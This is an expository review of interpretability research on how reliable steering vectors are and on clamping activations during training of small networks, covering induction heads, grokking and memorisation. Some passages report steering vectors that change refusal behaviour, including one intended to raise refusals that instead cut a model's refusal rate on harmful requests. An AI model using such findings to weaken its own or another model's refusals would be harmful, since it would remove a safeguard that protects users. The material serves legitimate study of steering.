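Most studies of steering report average effects, and an average can rise even if steering backfires on many inputs. For example, on multiple-choice questions where one of two answers shows the target behaviour, that answer's logit minus the other's measures how strongly the model leans towards the behaviour. If adding a vector changes this difference by +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3 on five questions, the average change is +1, but steering backfired on two of them. Changes of +1.2, +1.1, +1.0, +0.9 and +0.8 have the same average and no failures.

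A steering vector can make the desired answer less likely without changing the model's answer. If the logit difference between the desired answer and the alternative falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the desired answer only falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. But someone who steers a model to make it safer would still want to know how often the vector has the opposite effect.

### Inputs pushed the wrong way

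Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation for individual inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to build vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions, and tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions.

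*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours from the same collection on Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. If the effects followed a bell curve, this would mean the average effect was only 0.43 standard deviations. The two studies are not fully independent because they share a model and a question format. Neither tested free text.

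To first order, the effect of a push along a vector v is α(g·v), where the gradient g differs from prompt to prompt. On prompts where g·v is negative, a small push has the opposite of the intended effect.

Some of this variation comes from the answer format rather than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer labels to keep the letters "A" and "B" out of the vector, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B on one test of corrigibility and A on a test of self-awareness. Yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias, usually towards "yes". These biases explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours, but left most of it unexplained for others.

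The behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with these instructions correlated with steerability without them (0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but on average the vectors worked less well under the new prompts. They transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although this correlation was weak. This is a problem because steering is mainly used to make a model do things it wouldn't otherwise do.

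### Two measurements that predict failure

A difference in means averages the differences between paired examples, which may point in different directions. Suppose the differences for three pairs are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and all three point roughly the same way, with cosine similarities to the average of 1, 0.89 and 0.89. If the differences are instead (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), but the cosine similarities are 1, −0.45 and 0.45. For the second pair, steering along the average moves the activation away from the one that shows the behaviour.

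Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects, and worked in the wrong direction on fewer questions, for behaviours with higher agreement between the pairs. The same was true of behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. They measured separation as the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread around them. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of the positive examples fall on the negative side of the midpoint.

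Braun's thesis proposes these measurements as a practical diagnostic. They require only the activations used to build the vector, so a researcher can spot a vector that may be unreliable before steering with it. They don't show which inputs steering will fail on, and the evidence for them comes from one model.

Changing how the examples are written doesn't seem to help much. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments also found quite different vectors with similar average effects.

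### Does a method carry over to other models?

Two models are too few to show whether a steering method works in general. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on many more models, but not the difference-in-means method that Tan and Braun studied.

DoLa aims to make models more factual by changing the output instead of the activations. It applies the unembedding to an earlier layer to get the model's prediction there, then favours tokens whose probability has grown by the final layer. For example, if "Sydney" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers and "Canberra" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratios are 1 and 4, so DoLa picks "Canberra".

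The original study tested DoLa only on the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, choosing the best settings for each. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B but fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had scored answers without converting DoLa's outputs back into probabilities. Correcting this lowered Llama 7B's score on another TruthfulQA measure from 0.64 to 0.52, which was still better than its 0.41 without DoLa.

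DoLa assumes that the correct answer becomes more probable relative to incorrect ones in later layers. When Da Silva and colleagues checked this, both correct and incorrect answers had low probabilities in the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing a layer with an earlier one therefore does little to identify the correct answer.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. To get a function vector for "give the opposite", the researcher runs the model on many prompts that each contain ten pairs of opposites, averages the output of each of a few attention heads across the prompts, and sums the averages. Adding this vector to the stream should make the model produce opposites without any examples. A task vector is a whole activation saved from a prompt with five examples. It replaces the activation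 in the new prompt, so this method is a form of activation patching.

Da Silva and colleagues tested these three methods on 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks such as opposites, capital cities and translation. Performance varied a lot between families and sizes. Across the methods, many models showed no improvement and some got worse. An unlucky choice of layer can't explain these failures, because the team tried every layer in each model. A good result on one or two models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

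### Thirty-six writing styles

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied free text, so the multiple-choice format can't explain their results. They built vectors for 36 style preferences, from bullet points to rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping the text coherent. Language models scored style and coherence from 0 to 100.

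The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective in both models. Those for rhyme, screenplays, tweets, conditional sentences, question-and-answer format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective in both. The successful styles are mostly ones that chatbots already use and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token suits it poorly. It is harder to explain why emojis worked well only in Qwen and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

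The researchers had tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. Many of the vectors worked much less well for writing emails and especially summaries. Part of this change may come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different judge and scale. The tweet style, however, scored higher on the new tasks in both models.

Combining two vectors to get two styles at once lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method. When each vector kept its own tuned strength, coherence scores were only 37 to 65. Rescaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them raised coherence to between 76 and 97, but usually weakened the styles. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles.

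Averaging dilutes each vector as more are added. At a total strength of 8, two vectors are each added at strength 4, and four at strength 2. Subbiah and colleagues kept the total fixed as they added vectors, so some of the loss comes from this dilution. They suggest that a higher total might recover it, but that would mean tuning the strength again for each number of vectors.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

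Steering also needs to be compared with the alternatives, since a user who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. The concepts come from labels of sparse autoencoder features, and each has 144 training examples, written mostly by a language model.

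To test steering, each method must work a concept into the answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single zero rating makes the whole score zero, as happens when a model ignores the question and rambles about the bridge. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering-vector strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

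The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows detection scores averaged over all four layers and steering scores for one layer in each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
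| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | – | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| LoRA adapter | – | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.108 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.024 |

Prompting beat steering with a difference-in-means vector by a wide margin, and the gap was larger in the bigger model, which follows instructions better. Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, as Li and colleagues also found on TruthfulQA. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steered much better by training one direction for both detection and steering, and setting its strength by how strongly the concept is detected in the text.

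Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly labelled. An automated process wrote the labels, often by looking at single words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this hurt the results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and label features, and came close to LoRA's score. This is an improvement, but LoRA itself averaged 0.615 across the benchmark's four layers, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Relying on labelled examples also gives up some of the original appeal of autoencoders.

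The very low score for trained vectors is due more to how Wu and colleagues trained them, with the strength fixed at 1, than to any general weakness of vectors. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the strength along with the direction, and the same kind of vector scored 0.736 on the smaller model and 0.821 on the larger one.

AxBench also suits prompting, because its concepts are easy to name and the model is unlikely to refuse the request. The results might differ for a behaviour that is hard to describe, or for a model that does not follow the prompt.

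### Sharp directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) attributes the failures of steering to curvature, the vᵀHv term in the expansion from the theory section. Some directions can contribute far more to this term than others. Suppose v = (10, 1), with a curvature of 0.01 along the first axis and 10 along the second. Then vᵀHv is 0.01 × 100 + 10 × 1 = 11. The second component contributes 10 of this but makes up only 1% of the vector's squared length, so deleting it removes 91% of vᵀHv and barely changes the vector.

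Azizi and colleagues estimated the Hessian of the loss −log p, where p is the probability of a word that typically starts the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They call the 15 directions with the largest curvature "sharp". They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions.

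Steering with only the sharp part of the vector "reversed" the behaviour on 53 to 100% of inputs. The study counts an input as reversed if the steered model prefers the undesired word to the desired one, even if it already did so without steering, whereas Braun and colleagues compare the model with and without steering. By the study's measure, random vectors also gave rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions. The sharp directions exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36 conditions, including every condition for refusal in Llama. So the results support the claim that sharp directions work against the intended behaviour in some conditions, but not in all 36.

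The evidence from generated text is stronger. Subtracting the sharp part of the vector, which was 1 to 5% of its squared length, left a cleaned vector that steered better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of requests for harmful content. The original vector was supposed to increase refusals but lowered the rate to between 36 and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88 and 98%. Reversing the sign of the original vector also helped, but the cleaned vector beat the reversed one by 23 to 38 percentage points in the four conditions where the original had lowered refusals.

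The original vectors may have been unusually poor, though, because each was built from only 20 pairs of examples. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely from sample to sample. It would be useful to know how much the cleaning helps a vector built from several hundred examples.

### Basins that absorb small pushes

Another explanation starts from the fact that models keep writing sensible text after fairly rough changes to their activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took real activations from several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, rotated them gradually without changing their length, and measured how much the output of the next few layers changed at each angle. The output changed relatively little in the region around a real activation, which the researchers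 call a basin, so those layers shrink small disturbances there compared with elsewhere. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier where the output changed much faster.

If this is right, the same push can affect different inputs very differently. Suppose the boundary between an English basin and a Chinese one lies at 4 along the steering vector. A push of 2 moves one activation from 3 to 5 and changes the language. The same push moves another from 1 to 3, which is still inside the English basin, so the later layers undo much of the change. A much larger push would move both past the boundary, but it might carry the first one out the far side of the Chinese basin.

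In Llama 3 8B, compliant responses and refusals fell into different basins along a refusal vector. Moving only the first response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens stayed in that basin without further steering.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to set the steering strength separately for each input. Their adaptive method finds the bottom of the next basin along the steering vector and moves the activation there. They tested it by switching Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and counting how often the most likely next token was Chinese. "Best possible" uses the ideal strength for each token, chosen with knowledge of the result.

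| Strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Adaptive strength closed about 9% of the gap between tuned and ideal strength on Wikipedia, and about 41% on other web text. So most of the gain over an untuned vector came from ordinary tuning, although the adaptive method helped more on text unlike the tuning data. The test covers one language pair and one token at a time, and switching language is much easier to score than honesty or sycophancy. Basins also explain why steering can have no effect or go too far, but they explain less directly why a third of Braun's questions moved the wrong way.

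### Changing only the prompt's tokens

Adding a vector at every token keeps disturbing the model while it generates text. Bao and colleagues instead add a trained vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, then let the model generate its answer without further intervention. The vector still affects the answer because every later token can attend to the altered positions.

On AxBench, this method beat applying the same kind of vector at every token. With the better of two training objectives, it scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, both above prompting, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.905, well below prompting's 1.075.

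Bao and colleagues also measured accuracy on school mathematics problems while steering the model towards an unrelated concept. Qwen2.5-32B got 97% right unsteered, 93% when the prompt asked for the concept, 78% with a steering vector applied to four tokens, and 7% with a vector applied to every token. The prompts in this test were around 1,000 tokens long, and prompting for the concept also scored higher overall, at 1.47 compared with 1.04 for steering. Steering's advantage over prompting on AxBench therefore doesn't carry over to a harder task with longer prompts.

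### Replacing the vector with a learned flow

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, give up the fixed vector altogether. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network that reads a description of the concept and moves each activation in several steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) u(h_k, t_k, c)

Here u is the network's output, c is the description, N is the number of steps, t_k = kT/N is the time reached at step k, and T sets the overall strength. Unlike a fixed vector, u depends on the current activation, so activations from different inputs can move by different amounts. For example, if each step covers half of the remaining distance to 4, two steps move an activation of 0 to 3 and an activation of 3 to 3.75.

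Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts and tested it on unseen concepts. It used three steps and the same T for every concept, so it didn't need the per-concept tuning that ordinary vectors require. The table compares it with Bao and colleagues' vectors. Each group has its own prompting baseline because the concepts differ.

| Method on AxBench | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
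|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Trained vector on every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting, concepts new to FLAS | 0.762 | 1.091 | – |
| FLAS, same concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 | – |

FLAS clearly beat prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model it led by 0.022, which is close to a tie, given that its score on the smaller model had a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05. Using one step instead of three lowered the score on the smaller model from 1.015 to 0.837, so moving in stages helps.

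A steering method does not work well just because it is nonlinear or adapts to the input. Activation Transport, which adjusts each activation with a learned formula instead of a constant shift, scored at most 0.270 in the same comparison. Several other recent methods rotate activations or move them along curves, but Jin and colleagues note that the multi-step ones each target a single attribute and need paired examples for it.

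FLAS also uses far more parameters than a steering vector, with 98 million in its network for Gemma-2-2B compared with about two thousand in a vector for the same model. It overtook prompting only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The scoring may also be biased, since GPT-4o-mini both wrote the benchmark's examples of each concept and graded the answers. Methods trained on those examples could score higher by imitating the grader's style.

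Steering has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to override it. When Bao and colleagues added requests to the user's instructions asking the model to leave out the concept, prompting held up worst and vectors on every token held up best. But those vectors also did the most damage to the model's mathematics. The four-token version was a better compromise, though it still lost some resistance to the requests and some mathematical performance.

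## Holding parts of small networks fixed during training

Steering, ablation and patching usually act on a network that has already been trained. If researchers instead hold a part fixed throughout training, they can see what the network learns, and how fast, when that part is perfect or missing from the start. This requires many training runs and a precise idea of what the part should compute, so the clearest experiments use networks small enough to train in minutes.

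### Induction heads

Language models predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts because they have more preceding text to use. The term "in-context learning" can refer to this improvement or to learning a task from examples in the prompt. The weights stay the same in both cases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures the first kind by comparing a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th.

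An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the model later reads "Mrs", the head favours "D", the first token of "Dursley". It does the same with random strings of tokens, so it isn't relying on memorised phrases.

This normally takes two layers. For the head to find "D" when the current token is "Mrs", the key at "D" (the vector the head compares against) has to reflect the token before "D". But the stream at that position starts out with information about "D" only, so a previous-token head in an earlier layer first has to copy each token's identity into the next position.

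Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appears abruptly in models with at least two layers. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. As one would expect, the models with induction heads also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

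The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. The models might have learned at that point to pass information between layers, which would help induction heads and many other mechanisms.

### The smeared key

To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads were easier to form. In each head, they replaced the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the previous one:

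k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. At s = 0, the key at "D" is the key for "Mrs", so one layer can find the right position without a previous-token head.

With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result is more informative because a model with a single attention layer can't benefit from a general ability to combine attention layers. Barez and colleagues point out that the smeared key tests whether forming induction heads causes in-context learning, whereas deleting an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage.

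Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They consider the experiment only weak evidence about large models, which may also use other mechanisms.

### A task that needs in-context learning

The smeared key makes one step easier but doesn't show what else a network has to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, separated the steps by clamping activations throughout training. They compare this to optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to switch particular neurons on or off with light.

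Their network had to label handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, as in A 0 B 1 A, where the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so learning a fixed label for each character was useless. With 50 characters and five labels, there were 78,400 training sequences. The network was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks, and a normal training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

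Accuracy first settled at about 50%. Random guessing among all five labels would give 20%. By then the network had learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels held out of training, so it had not just memorised the sequences.

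All eight heads in the second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Deleting the strongest one from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and deleting any other made almost no difference. These single deletions understate what a head can do, because when Singh and colleagues deleted the other seven, the strongest reached 98% accuracy on its own. The second layer's heads work in parallel and don't receive one another's output, so this is redundancy, unlike the self-repair seen in trained language models.

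Next they trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the rest switched off throughout. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though the jump came later than with all eight. The extra heads speed up learning, but the network can learn the task without them. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full network, but the rest of the order didn't match. For example, the second strongest head in the full network was the third slowest to learn alone.

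### Why several slow parts make a sudden jump

A jump after a long plateau can come from several parts that are useless without each other. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, which in its simplest form has three numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The gradient for a has size (1 − abc)·bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so a hardly changes. The same is true of b and c, and the loss stays flat until all three have slowly grown. Clamping c to 1 raises the gradient for a to 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Clamping b to 1 as well raises it to 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. Each small step then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a and 1, so the loss falls smoothly from the start.

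This suggests a way to find the parts of a real circuit. If the loss still has a plateau and a jump after one part is clamped to its ideal behaviour, then at least two interacting parts remain to be learned. If the loss falls smoothly, probably only one remains. Singh and colleagues applied this to the network with only its fastest second-layer head active:

| Held at its ideal behaviour | How they held it | What happened to the loss |
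|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Long plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | One first-layer head always attends to the token before | Much the same as with no clamp |
| All of the first layer's job | For A 0 B 1 A, the second layer's attention is computed from A A 0 B A | Sharper jump, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Finding the right label | The second-layer head attends only to the correct label | Smooth fall with no jump |
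| Copying the label to the output | The head's attention scores for the two labels become their logits | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's job and copying | Both of those clamps together | Closer to a smooth fall |

They infer three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward. The second matches the repeated character to its earlier occurrence. The third copies the label that the head finds into the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two because they assumed that copying to the output was easy.

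The count of three depends on judging the shapes of loss curves, and the last curve in the table is only roughly smooth. Clamping the first layer also makes the task easier than in the real network, because the second layer receives clean signals instead of a sum of several. The main results held for five sets of starting weights.

A prediction about the data provides better support. More characters should make matching harder, because the network has to tell more of them apart, and more labels should make copying harder. In the ordinary network, both changes delayed the jump, so their effects looked alike. With the other two subcircuits clamped, adding characters slowed matching but not copying, and adding labels slowed copying but not matching.

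### Why the clamp has to stay on during training

Singh and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute: they trained the network normally, saved checkpoints, and inserted the ideal attention pattern into each one afterwards. With this method, the loss dropped abruptly even when copying was the only step left to the network, whereas it fell smoothly when the same pattern was clamped throughout training. In the toy example, inserting the pattern afterwards is like setting b and c to 1 briefly to see how good a has become, while clamping it throughout training is like keeping them at 1 so that a can learn at its own speed. In normal training, copying improves late because the gradient that would improve it is weak until matching works.

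They also explain why they fixed activations and not weights. When they froze the first layer at values from an already trained network, the second layer learned far faster if that network had started from the same random weights as the new one. First layers from other starting points compute the same results but write them along different directions in the stream, so the second layer must first learn to read those directions. Experiments with frozen weights therefore partly measure how well the two layers happen to match.

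Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a similar account from theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and they find in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it. These three dimensions are directions in weight space, not steps that can be clamped, so they can't be equated with the three subcircuits.

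### A clamp that produces a different solution

The clamps so far changed how fast the network learned, but one of Singh and colleagues' experiments changed what it learned. They forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training and left the others free. The network still solved the task, without the usual plateau. It copied both labels from the sequence and then subtracted the one that the clamped head attended to.

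Suppose the input is A 0 B 1 A. If the network adds 5 to the logits of both 0 and 1, and the clamped head subtracts 5 from the logit of 1, the output is 0, as it would be with an ordinary induction head.

When Singh and colleagues set the head to divide its attention equally between the two labels, the network did not use it and formed induction heads elsewhere as usual. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean example of an intervention on activations determining which of two solutions a network learns. They sometimes saw the subtracting solution arise without intervention when there were only two labels. They suggest that this solution is hard to learn with more labels because a partly formed version works for only some pairs of labels.

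### Delaying the switch from memorising to a rule

The network in Singh and colleagues' task had a partial solution at first, whereas a network that groks starts with a complete solution to the training data that is useless on other data. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They trained it on 1,881 of the 9,409 possible sums. It memorised these within about 500 steps, but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% accuracy on the rest.

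One common explanation involves the overall size of the weights. Truong and colleagues propose instead that the network generalises when its activations become concentrated in a few directions. They measure this just before the output with spectral entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log d

Here p₁ is the share of the activations' variance along the direction where they vary most, p₂ is the share along the next, and d is the number of dimensions. With four dimensions, H is 1 when the shares are equal, about 0.68 when they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 when a single direction has all the variance.

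H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the networks generalised. In all ten runs, H began to drop rapidly before generalisation, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The paper's claim that H crosses a threshold of 0.609 before every network generalises can't be right as stated, because in one run H was still 0.654 at generalisation.

To test whether the fall in H matters, they mixed activations between training examples at every step, before computing the loss:

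z′ = 0.9z + 0.1z_other

Here z_other belongs to another example in the same batch. The table shows how long the networks took to generalise. In the third condition, the researchers also rescaled the weights throughout training so that their overall size changed as it did in normal training.

| Condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
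| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with weight size matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The delay from mixing alone is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the delay with matched weights is much clearer (p = 0.00005), so a change in the size of the weights is unlikely to explain the delay. But matching the weights made the delay longer, which suggests that the rescaling has some effect of its own.

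It is less clear that the delay comes from spectral entropy. If the mixed examples are independent, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p₁, p₂, … and H stay the same. Mixing can therefore affect H only by changing what the network learns, and that change could also affect generalisation. Mixing also adds part of another example's answer to each example, which makes the task harder. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out side effects such as altered gradients.

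Low entropy is not enough for a network to generalise. In an MLP, a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, H fell to 0.15 but accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task generalised after about 1,600 steps. The experiment does show that a small, constant disturbance of the activations can postpone the switch from memorising to the rule by thousands of steps, though nearly all the disturbed networks still made the switch.

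### Editing the output weights of a network that memorises

When the training data contains wrong labels, image classifiers first learn to recognise the objects, then lose accuracy on new images as they memorise the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) show in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* that much of the lost ability often remains inside the network. They call this latent generalization.

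It could survive because the typical activation for the label "cat" can still resemble that of a real cat, even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and a researcher replaces 40% of the labels with random ones. A random label is right one time in ten, so 64% of the images labelled "cat" still show cats, and each of the other nine classes makes up 4%. Even with 80% replaced, cats make up 28% and each other class 8%.

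Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe uses this. For each label, it takes the last hidden layer's activations on all training images with that label and finds the single direction that best fits them. It then projects a new image's activation onto each direction and assigns the label with the largest projection. The probe uses only the corrupted labels, but it often classifies new images much better than the network does.

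Because the probe is linear, it can replace the network's own output layer. If v_cat is the direction for "cat", the researchers use it as the row of the output matrix that computes the logit for "cat", and set all the biases to zero. The logit becomes v_cat·h, and the network makes exactly the same predictions as the probe. In most of the networks tested, making this edit late in training improved accuracy on new images without any further training. With few corrupted labels, however, it made ResNet-18, the most modern of the networks, less accurate, because its late layers held no better information than its output already used.

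The researchers then made the edit at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training data) and continued training on the same corrupted labels for another 60. The results were mixed:

- Convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing kept most of the improvement when few or a moderate number of labels were wrong.
- A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, improved briefly and then followed much the same course as without the edit.
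- An MLP trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels corrupted ended up worse than if nobody had edited it.

Each of these results comes from a single run, so the differences between networks may be partly chance. The improvement tends to fade, which is unsurprising because fitting the wrong labels still lowers the loss and the output weights can change again. Singh and colleagues kept their clamps in place throughout training, whereas this edit is made only once.

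### Telling two solutions apart

All these experiments depend on knowing which solution a network has learned, and two networks can pass the same held-out test with different solutions. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) look for such differences by examining networks whose weights lie between those of the two.

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained networks, the straight line between them consists of

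θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

for t from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The networks are linearly connected if the loss along the line never rises above the corresponding mixture of the losses at the two ends. If both ends have a loss of 0.1 and the midpoint has a loss of 2, there is a barrier between them.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier means the two networks use different mechanisms. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but can put a barrier between the two versions, so the researchers match up the networks' neurons before checking for a barrier. They show that the conjecture holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and otherwise rely on experiments.

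But two models with no barrier between them can still rely on different inputs. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁ always equals x₂ and the answer is always their sum. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit perfectly, as does every point between them, such as (1, 1), so there is no barrier. However, the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so for the input (1, 0) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.

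The researchers also tested networks directly on inputs like this, by adding a small box to some CIFAR-10 images at a position that indicated the correct class. A network trained on these images can classify them using the object or the box, and it tends to use the box because that is easier. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes, which one might expect to end its reliance on the box. The table gives accuracy for a network that had boxes in 60% of its original training images.

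| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, object replaced by another | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network appears to work well on images without boxes. But a misplaced box cuts its accuracy to 23.6%, and in the last row its predictions mostly follow the box rather than the object. The fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so fine-tuning didn't penalise relying on them. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept the original's mechanism. A large learning rate produced a barrier between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

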